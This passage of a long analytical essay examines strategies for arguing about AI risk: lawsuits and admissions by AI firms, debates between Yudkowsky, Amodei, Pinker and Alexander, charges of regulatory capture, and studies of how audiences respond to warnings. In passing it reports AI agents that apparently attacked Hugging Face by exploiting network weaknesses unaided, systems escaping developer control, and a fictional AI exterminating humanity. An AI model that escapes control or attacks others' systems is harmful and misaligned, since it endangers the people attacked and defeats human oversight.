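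Courts generally let plaintiffs use a defendant's own statements as evidence, and a company that has publicly called its product dangerous will struggle to dismiss the same claim as absurd. But some of the quotations are weaker evidence than others. Sam Altman seems to have been joking in 2015 when he said that AI will "most likely lead to the end of the world", but that there will be great companies in the meantime. Amodei's 25 per cent estimate covers bad futures in general, not only human extinction. Companies selling shares also have a legal reason to list every risk they can think of.

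The admissions matter more for some of the plaintiffs' claims than for others. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists five practices that the complaint calls unlawful:

- letting AI systems improve themselves
- developing human-level AI or superintelligence
- deploying systems that pose catastrophic risks
- deploying systems that hack other people's computers
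- deploying systems that can escape their developers' control

The plaintiffs can support the last two with incidents that have already happened, but they rely heavily on forecasts, including the defendants' own, for the first two. No court has yet ruled on any of this. If the quotations help the plaintiffs win, company lawyers will presumably tell executives to stop giving such estimates, and later campaigners will have less to quote.

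The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* that California's attorney general filed against OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack avoids the forecasts and dismisses "science fiction fantasies" about rogue AI. It says the attack was foreseeable because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. The complaint still concedes that the models are capable, since it describes them as able to find unknown weaknesses in computer networks and exploit them unaided. But it concerns only what the models did in July, so the state does not have to prove anything about superintelligence. This narrow focus also gives a judge less reason to stop the whole industry.

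Agreeing with the developers has also given these advocates a hearing that sceptics lack, as Salvaggio conceded. By late 2026 the main proposals discussed in Washington came from people who expected AI to become far more powerful, though none had become law. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, reports that federal legislation had largely stalled but might move when Democrats took control of Congress in January. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, describes the reception outside Anthropic as chilly.

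### Did the warnings build the industry?

In February 2023 Altman wrote on Twitter that Yudkowsky had "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else". He said Yudkowsky had got many people interested in AGI, helped DeepMind raise money when few investors took it seriously, and played a critical role in the decision to start OpenAI.

Landau-Taylor describes several ties between the movement and AI companies. Peter Thiel, DeepMind's first investor, donated to Yudkowsky's institute and met DeepMind's founder at one of its events. Jaan Tallinn, another major donor to the movement, was also an early investor in DeepMind. Musk and the researcher Ilya Sutskever signed an open letter on AI safety at a Future of Life Institute conference in 2015 and helped found OpenAI months later. In 2017 Open Philanthropy, which funded much of the movement's work, gave OpenAI $30 million. Landau-Taylor says that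 in 2013 he asked two of the movement's leaders whether their warnings might speed up the research. Both found this plausible, and neither argued that the benefits would outweigh that risk.

This is much better evidence that critics help promoters than Vinsel or Nordmann offered, because it identifies investors and founders whom the warnings reached. Altman might have been teasing a critic, but he was there when OpenAI began. Nobody can measure how much later the same companies would have appeared without the warnings. Academic researchers showed in 2012 that neural networks could beat other methods of recognising images, and large technology companies were soon hiring these researchers.

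The attention hazard has also shrunk. In 2013, a wealthy person could hear a warning and learn of an idea they had never considered, but by 2026 investors already knew, without hearing it from Yudkowsky, that AI might be valuable. The harm done by early warnings is therefore a poor reason to stop giving warnings now.

Landau-Taylor expects governments to respond as investors did. He argues that if campaigners convince the American government that AI is supremely powerful, the government will develop it for military purposes, as it has with other powerful technologies. The record so far is mixed. President Trump has promoted rapid development to stay ahead of China, but Amodei reports that the White House has also established a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents and backed independent evaluators inside companies.

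He also doubts that delay would help, because he thinks American institutions are getting worse, and he complains that nobody can explain why going slower would lead to better decisions. Altman has since offered an explanation, saying after the July attack that developers might have to pace AI to give society time "to harden around some of these new capability levels". This is quite concrete for cyberattacks, because delay gives engineers time to repair weak software before attackers have the stronger model. It is less convincing for dangers that nobody yet knows how to defend against.

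### "We must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first"

Anyone who says that AI will be immensely powerful also gives governments a reason to want it before their rivals do. Lewis Strauss used this reason to argue for the hydrogen bomb in 1949, and Amodei uses a version of it today. He wants to slow AI development, but one reason he gives for not stopping is the danger that authoritarian states would build it first.

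These two aims limit each other. Three waits of 60 to 90 days would take six to nine months, so a country with a shorter lead would lose it unless its rivals also slowed down. To address this, Amodei proposes restricting China's access to advanced chips while seeking a safety agreement with it. The restrictions would preserve the lead needed to slow down without falling behind, but they may also make China less willing to cooperate.

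Yudkowsky and Soares can reject the race more simply, because they think nobody would win it. Coming first matters only if the builder can control the superintelligence, so the argument for racing weakens as the chance of escape rises. If that chance is only 10 per cent, coming first matters in 90 per cent of cases, and a government will find it hard not to race. The race argument therefore follows from conceding that AI will be both powerful and controllable. A government that believed AI would be powerful and uncontrollable would have as little reason to race to build it as to build mirror bacteria.

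Fear of losing control of a superintelligence will restrain the American and Chinese governments only if both share it. If China thinks it can control a superintelligence, American fears will not stop it from building one, and a fearful American government will still want to stop China. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore need a treaty backed by force and cannot rely on each country's caution.

### Who gains from the warning?

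When a company says its own product needs regulation, people reasonably ask what the company would gain. Trump adviser David Sacks called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that a company was using rules to protect itself from competition, according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). He had accused Anthropic of the same thing a year earlier. In Paris in February 2025, Vice President JD Vance said that when a large established company asks for safety rules, people should ask whether the rules would benefit the public or the company.

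This argument has some merit. Terry notes that Amodei publicised the fact that Anthropic had voluntarily adopted some of the measures he wants to impose on everyone, and a new law will cost a company that already complies less than it costs its competitors. Willison reports that Amodei has called for a crackdown on "industrial-scale distillation", in which a developer trains a model on answers from another developer's model. A crackdown might keep dangerous abilities away from hostile governments, and it would also protect Anthropic's products from cheap imitations.

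But how plausible the accusation is depends on the proposal. A speed limit on the most advanced models would most restrain the leading companies, including Anthropic. Yudkowsky and Soares's ban would end the main business of all of them, so it can hardly be a plot to enrich any. A company's motives also do not show whether its product is dangerous, just as Smalley's interest in public support for nanotechnology did not show whether assemblers would work.

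In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, Ball says the AI industry imposed the story that AI could destroy humanity. Landau-Taylor's history suggests that Ball has the order wrong, since Yudkowsky's circle was telling the story before OpenAI or Anthropic existed. The companies did not invent it, though they may have found it useful later.

Companies that act together on the warning also risk antitrust lawsuits. After Amodei called for a slowdown in September 2026 and leaders of rival companies supported him, customers' lawyers treated their shared concern as a conspiracy. Associated Press' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reports the claim that the four companies unlawfully coordinated to slow AI, which might harm paying subscribers. A law requiring all developers to slow down would avoid this problem, and American antitrust rules generally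 allow competitors to lobby together for one.

### Alarm without reassurance

Many people who hear a developer say that its product might kill everyone will wonder why the developer is still building it. Gardels (2026) raises this objection in the title of *Conceding AI Danger Raises, Not Reduces, Public Anxiety*, and asks in the subtitle whether to "pace the frontier" or pull the plug.

Raising public anxiety is a drawback mainly for those who want to keep building AI. Yudkowsky and Soares believe that the chief obstacle to a ban is that people do not understand the threat, so they would see public fear as progress. Amodei has to frighten people enough to win a law while reassuring them enough to let Anthropic continue. He says the risks can be very small with the right choices, but Stanton reports that he also says the public should not trust large technology companies to regulate themselves.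 He promises that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely, but until there is a law, Anthropic itself would make that judgment.

Alarm could still hurt advocates of a ban if people concluded that nothing could be done, or suspected that someone was manipulating them. Lind (2026), in *‘AI extinction’ is the new Covid panic*, compares fear of extinction to the earlier panic over Covid. Advocates can make people less likely to give up by naming something they can do. Yudkowsky and Soares, for example, describe emergency shutdown switches for chips and data centres, a cheap step that they admit would not solve the problem alone.

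### Disputing the danger

Opponents of restriction can also deny the danger while accepting that the technology works. On 14 September 2026 Trump called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax", the Associated Press reported. He has encouraged companies to develop AI quickly because he expects it to matter in the competition with China. By November, Swenson reports, he had expressed openness to more guardrails.

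Steven Pinker, a psychologist at Harvard, made a more careful argument in an exchange with Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger who helped write AI 2027. Alexander had challenged him to a public debate. In *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, Pinker (2026) declined because he thought debates reward clever insults more than truth. He accepted that AI's dangers were real but called most stories of extinction "preposterous", including the one in which a machine turns human bodies into paperclips.

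Pinker's first argument was that these stories treat intelligence as a single quantity that can grow until it becomes omniscience. He thinks any intelligent system is a mechanism good at some problems and bad at others, and that it is limited by its knowledge of the world, which it can gain only by observation and experiment.

In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, Alexander (2026) answered that he needed no theory of intelligence. He argued that GPT-6 is plainly more intelligent than GPT-3, that its successors will be more intelligent still, and that nobody has given a good reason why progress should stop just short of human ability. He added that the models best at translation also tend to be the best at writing sonnets and forecasting politics, which suggests their abilities rise together.

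He then reviewed Pinker's record. In 2022 the two had discussed why GPT-3 could not say how many trophies were on a table after someone added one to the two already there. Alexander expected larger models to manage it and Pinker doubted that they would, but GPT-4 could. In 2023 Pinker pointed out that a chatbot could not infer that someone alive in the morning and the evening was alive in the afternoon, and said of the technology, "I doubt it will improve exponentially." Alexander noted that by October 2026 an OpenAI model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics.

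This is strong evidence against Pinker's forecasts and some evidence against his view of intelligence, but it does not address his point about experiments. A mathematician can prove a theorem by reasoning alone, but someone designing a new disease has to find out how it behaves in living bodies. A better reasoner would probably need fewer experiments, but nobody knows how many fewer.

In *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, Pinker (2026) replied in November by quoting the darker of AI 2027's two endings, in which an AI silently infects most of humanity with engineered germs in 2030 and then kills them with a chemical spray. The passage does sound far-fetched, but that doesn't show extinction is unlikely, because a detailed story is always less likely than the general outcome it illustrates. If a scenario has ten steps and each has an 80 per cent chance of following from the last, the whole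 scenario has a chance of only about 11 per cent, and humanity could still die out in some other way.

Pinker has a stronger case about the numbers. Alexander has put the chance that AI wipes out humanity at between one in five and one in three. There is no record of past extinctions from which to calculate such a figure, and Robbins (2026), in the satire *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*, quotes Pinker's description of such estimates as "moods with decimal points". Robbins also observes that both men think AI is dangerous, favour regulating it and oppose banning it. If so, they are fairly close on what governments should do, despite their long quarrel about what AI can become.

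### Do the sceptics help the other side?

Kagan-Kans complained that if AI is fake, nobody needs to do anything about it. Some opponents of regulation have used that reasoning. In August 2025 Sacks, a White House adviser, wrote on X that "the Doomer narratives were wrong", because the leading models were performing about equally well and none was racing towards godlike intelligence. That autumn, the magazine *N+1* predicted that progress would stall. Sacks and the magazine wanted very different policies, but both told readers not to expect superintelligence soon.

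| Who | How capable will AI become? | How dangerous is it? | What should happen? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky and Soares | Far beyond people, at an unknown date | Nobody can control it with present methods | A worldwide ban |
| Amodei | Beyond people in field after field | Care can make the risks very small | Slower development, with democracies ahead |
| Trump | Powerful enough to matter against China | Fear of extinction is a "hoax" | Rapid development with few rules |
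| Pinker | Good at some things and bad at others | Real dangers, but mostly not extinction | Regulation without a ban, by Robbins's account |
| Doctorow | Unable to do most people's jobs | It harms workers when bosses believe the sales pitch | Burst the investment bubble |

The premise is useful to someone resisting a treaty on superintelligence, but it does not fit the rest of the White House's case. If chatbots merely rearrange words, the United States has little to fear from China building better ones and little reason to speed up planning approval for data centres. Trump's position depends on AI being strong enough to win a contest between great powers but too weak, or too obedient, to threaten its owners, and Doctorow and Bender's arguments do not support the claim that it is that strong.

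Sceptics' statements also don't help an official oppose laws on false arrests, automated hiring or unsafe medical software, because the case for those laws is that the machines fail. The statements mostly weaken the case for laws about future systems, and a sceptic can limit that damage too. Marcus does so by saying that he expects language models to disappoint and that governments should prepare a treaty in case they do not. An official who quoted only his prediction would be misrepresenting him. That would be harder to say of an official who quoted a critic who has declared the whole subject a myth.

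## Experiments on how audiences respond

Much of the debate about strategy consists of guesses about how audiences will respond. Critics say that warnings of catastrophe distract the public, campaigners disagree about whether to open with extinction, and many people have theories about how audiences react when a speaker admits doubt. Researchers have tested some of these guesses, and most of the recent tests used messages about AI.

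### Does catastrophe distract from present harms?

Like Nordmann, who claimed that ethical concern is scarce, many critics complain that talk of extinction from AI draws attention away from biased software and lost jobs. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested this complaint in three online experiments in 2024, with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants were randomly assigned to read five news headlines about AI's existential risks, its immediate harms or its benefits, while a control group read none. To keep the tone consistent across topics, ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of *The New York Times*.

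Reading about existential risks raised people's ratings of AI's capacity to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. Their ratings of its capacity to cause immediate harms did not fall and, if anything, rose slightly. People in the third experiment thought immediate harms were more likely than catastrophe, regardless of what they had read.

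One result in the second experiment pointed the other way. People who had read about existential risks rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. The drop just missed the usual standard of statistical significance after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for testing dozens of predictions. In the third experiment, with 4,800 people, ratings were 0.11 points higher instead. The reported figures imply a margin of error of about 0.3 points either way, so this result is hard to reconcile with a drop of 0.42 but compatible with a drop of 0.1.

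This is good evidence about what individuals think just after reading the news, but many critics who complain of distraction are worried about institutions. Even if voters can worry about two things at once, a legislator with time for only one AI bill could still pick the wrong one. The commentary *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* welcomed the finding and said people should generally assume that such claims of distraction are false, but it included no new test. No independent team appears to have repeated the experiments.

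The experiments also provide some evidence about criti-hype. The warnings made AI seem more powerful, at least as a source of danger, but this does not show that they made anyone more likely to buy a chatbot or invest in the company behind it.

### Extinction against jobs, children and data centres

In 2026 the AI researcher Andrew Ng complained in his newsletter that "a large study" by a British group had tested which messages would alarm people about AI. According to *How Anti-AI Propaganda Hurts the Public*, the study found that warnings of extinction largely failed, while messages about AI-enabled warfare and environmental damage were more effective.

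Ng did not name the group, but his description mostly fits a randomised trial run in March 2026 by the Social Change Lab, a British organisation that studies protest movements. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, reports some of the results. In the trial, 3,467 British adults read about harms from AI, and the researchers measured how willing they were to act. On the resulting index, environmental harms scored 100, job losses 58, damage to relationships 38 and human extinction 14. More than a quarter of participants signed a real petition for AI regulation. Ng also mentioned harm to children, which the essay says the trial did not cover, so he may have been drawing on a second study.

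The top score of exactly 100 suggests that the researchers scaled the other results to the best one. The essay does not give the share of people who signed after reading each message, so the scores do not show that environmental messages are seven times as effective. The lab planned for eight groups in its earlier funding request, Manifund's *How to mobilize people on AI risk*. If the British trial kept eight equal groups, each had about 430 people. With roughly a quarter signing, a gap of less than six percentage points between two groups could easily be due to chance.

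According to the essay, anger was the only emotion that predicted action. But people who already wanted regulation may have been angrier to begin with, so a campaign that made others angry might not get them to sign.

An American study found a similar result on extinction using a different method. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) showed each of 1,063 people 15 sets of four messages, drawn at random from 18, and asked which message in each set was the most compelling and which the least. Messages about jobs did best on average, followed by messages about children. Those about weapons of mass destruction ranked in the middle, and those about existential risk ranked last.

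This method is good at ranking messages, because people can't call all of them important, but less good at showing whether a message persuades anyone. Someone who finds all four messages convincing still has to name one as the least compelling, and the study didn't measure anyone's opinion before and after. The paper's own focus groups illustrate the difference between importance and persuasion, since people cared a great deal about jobs but rarely connected their own prospects to politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain.

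Trippenbach and colleagues, several of whom work for organisations that want more public engagement with AI risk, partly attribute the result to people pushing away reminders of death. Their survey did not test that explanation, and the psychological research behind it is weaker than they suggest. In a study published in 2022, about 20 laboratories repeated a classic experiment on reminders of death and found little sign of the expected effect.

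Other tests show that many kinds of message can raise concern:

- Abel Brodeur, an economist at the University of Ottawa, and two colleagues ran an experiment with 2,142 Americans in 2025. Messages about AI's environmental costs increased support for regulating it.
- *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* reports a study led by Tabi Ward, in which 1,794 people in three countries read a short story about a danger such as deepfakes or chemical weapons. Concern rose after every story.
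- In a pilot study of about 100 people by Noah Wilson, 52 per cent said they had become moderately or much more concerned about catastrophic risks after reading a three-minute article about superintelligence. People asked whether an article has changed their minds may say yes to be agreeable.

A survey at Harvard produced the most striking figures but is the hardest to generalise from. In March 2026, 89 people answered the same questions before and after a talk and a two-sided conversation about Yudkowsky and Soares's book. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median estimate afterwards of 70 per cent for the chance that unimpeded AI development would lead to extinction or severe disempowerment. People who attend such events are not typical, and the survey had no comparison group.

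The order of the public's worries also varies. *Persuasion with precision*, a study of 2,004 British adults by the consultancy Teneo in May 2026, found that safety, misuse, fraud and loss of control worried people more than jobs did. Of the arguments for AI that the study tested, only one clearly changed minds. A message about improving public services, especially the National Health Service, raised support for AI from 45 to 56 per cent. A near and concrete benefit can evidently move opinion too, and a campaign's opponents can cite one in reply.

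None of these studies explains why extinction messages do badly. An extinction message is more frightening and more distant than one about data centres, and it depends on a technology that nobody has built, so any of these differences could be the cause. Some people may reject it because they don't believe that anyone will build superintelligence. If so, campaigners would need better evidence that it can be built, because talking about water use instead wouldn't address that disbelief.

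Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups held in July and August, after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, in which American conservatives and liberals recorded their reactions as they listened. The account that worked with both groups began with present problems such as jobs and harm to children, then described the Hugging Face attack, and only then turned to catastrophe. Hearing about the attack may have made the warning of catastrophe easier to believe, but focus groups are small, and no participant heard the same account without the attack.

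Advocates also have to persuade politicians, as well as ordinary voters. The LessWrong essay argues against leading with extinction, but it reports that the campaign group ControlAI used the extinction argument to persuade more than 100 British parliamentarians to back AI safety measures publicly. Unlike a survey participant, a politician who has an hour with a campaigner can ask questions.

Ng objected mainly to groups that survey the public to find whatever message will turn people against AI. He said he respected someone who sincerely feared extinction, though he deeply disagreed. Campaigners are entitled to stress whichever of their real concerns an audience shares. But a group that mainly fears superintelligence and talks only about electricity bills may win a law that covers only electricity bills. The essay replies that narrow causes can lead to broad laws, as campaigns for child safety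 did in Britain, but concedes that the link to rules for the most advanced AI is the least proven part of its case.

### Two arguments at once

Advocates who argue in the alternative risk sounding inconsistent, as critics of the Strategic Defense Initiative did to its supporters. Research on "two-sided" messages, which mention opposing arguments as well as the speaker's own, gives a rough idea of the risk. In 1999 the communication scholar Daniel O'Keefe combined the results of about 100 comparisons of two-sided and one-sided messages. Two-sided messages that refuted the objections they raised were slightly more persuasive than one-sided messages (average correlation about 0.08), while those that left the objections unanswered were slightly less persuasive (about −0.05).

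Both effects are small. A correlation of 0.08 corresponds roughly to persuading 54 per cent of one audience and 46 per cent of another. But the effects suggest that an advocate who concedes that the technology might work should immediately explain why restriction would still be justified.

Two-sided messages are only loosely comparable to arguing in the alternative. Many of the studies O'Keefe collected were about advertisements. Also, a two-sided message presents reasons for opposite conclusions, while an advocate arguing in the alternative gives two reasons for the same conclusion that start from opposite assumptions. An audience might find that more suspicious than an honest account of the other side, or might not notice that the assumptions conflict.

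The other worry is that adding a weak argument to a strong one makes the whole case less persuasive. If people add up the arguments they hear, a strong argument worth 8 and a weak one worth 4 are together worth 12. If they average them, the pair is worth only 6, less than the strong argument alone. In 2017 Niro Sivanathan and Hemant Kakkar reported six experiments, with about 3,000 Americans, in which people did something like averaging. Participants judged a drug less dangerous when its advertisement listed both serious and minor side effects than when it listed only the serious ones.

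How closely people pay attention also matters. In a 1984 experiment by Richard Petty and John Cacioppo, students read either three or nine arguments for a new compulsory exam. Those who thought the exam would not affect them were more persuaded by nine arguments than by three, even when the arguments were poor. Those who expected to take it were less persuaded by nine poor arguments than by three. A doubtful technical claim may therefore do advocates much more harm before a committee that has hired its own engineers than in a leaflet.

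A careful reader would not take a warning about heart attacks less seriously because the drug also causes a mild rash, since the rash has no bearing on whether the drug causes heart attacks. But when a technology would be dangerous because it works, doubt about whether it can be built can weaken the warning even for an audience that reasons perfectly. Experiments on drug advertisements cannot show how large that effect would be.

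### Admitting doubt

Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues tested whether admitting uncertainty reduces an audience's trust, as speakers often fear. They published five experiments in 2020 with a total of 5,780 participants, including one experiment on the BBC News website. People read about figures such as the unemployment rate, with or without a statement that the true number might be higher or lower. They noticed the uncertainty, but their trust in the number and its source fell only a little. Most of the fall came when the text expressed the uncertainty in words, while a numerical range barely reduced trust.

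That favours an advocate who says "10 to 30 years", as two signatories of the mirror-life warning did, over one who says "quite likely", as Joy did. But everyone agrees that unemployment exists and can be counted. Doubt about whether a technology will ever work is closer to a disagreement among experts than to a margin of error, and audiences seem to tolerate disagreement less well. In a 2020 review of experiments on scientific uncertainty, Abel Gustafson and Ronald Rice found that reports of disagreement between scientists often did harm, while technical statements such as error ranges usually did none and sometimes helped.

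False confidence can also backfire later, when the claim turns out to be wrong. In a 2022 experiment by Eleonore Batteux and colleagues, about 300 British adults read an announcement about a Covid vaccine that either sounded certain or stated the uncertainties. Everyone then read that the vaccine was less effective than the announcement had suggested. Trust and willingness to be vaccinated held up better among people who had been told about the uncertainty at the start. This is the closest parallel to an advocate who says that something cannot be built and is then proved wrong. However, the participants learned of the error within minutes, while Smalley's audience could have waited decades.

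### The comparison nobody has made

No published experiment appears to have directly compared "it cannot be built" with "it can be built but should not be" as arguments for the same restriction. The AI studies compare one harm with another, and the older research concerns advertisements, exams and statistics, so advocates choosing between the two arguments are relying on analogy.

A fairly simple experiment would fill the gap. Researchers would describe a fictional technology that a company wants to develop, say a microbe that spreads through soil, and propose a ban with a stated cost. They would tell participants that the case was invented, so nobody would leave with a false belief about a real one. Participants would be randomly assigned to four groups, or arms:

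1. One arm reads only the description and the proposed ban.
2. Another also reads that the microbe will never work, so the country should not waste effort and land on it.
3. Another reads that it will work and would be dangerous.
4. The last reads that it probably won't work and would be dangerous if it did.

The arguments should be equally long and come from the same named scientist. The main outcome would be support for the ban on a scale from 0 to 100. Participants would also estimate the chance that the technology will work and say how much they trust the scientist.

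A month later, half of each arm would read that a laboratory had made the microbe work, while the other half would read unrelated news about the company. Everyone would then rate the ban again, along with a new warning from the same scientist on another subject. Ratings from the half that read unrelated news would show how much support had faded by itself.

Suppose the second wave produced these invented results:

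| Argument in the first wave | Support if nobody demonstrates the technology | Support after a demonstration |
|---|---|---|
| It will never work | 58 | 40 |
| It will work and is dangerous | 53 | 57 |
| It probably won't work, but ban it anyway | 56 | 54 |

The best argument would then depend on the chance of a demonstration during the campaign. Disputing feasibility would win the most support on average if that chance was below about one in eight, arguing in the alternative would if it was between one in eight and one in two, and conceding would if it was higher.

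If ratings had a standard deviation of 30 points, which is about typical for such scales, the researchers would need 565 people in each arm to detect a five-point difference in the first wave. With the same sample, they could also detect whether a demonstration changed support by about ten points more in one arm than in another. To allow for dropouts, they would need to recruit roughly 700 people per arm, or 2,800 in total.

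Repeating the experiment with a technology that is dangerous because people rely on it, such as a faulty medical test, would show whether audiences respond differently to doubt about that kind of technology. It would also double the number of participants to 5,600. Another version could add an opponent who asks why anyone should ban something that doesn't work, since real campaigners are seldom unopposed.
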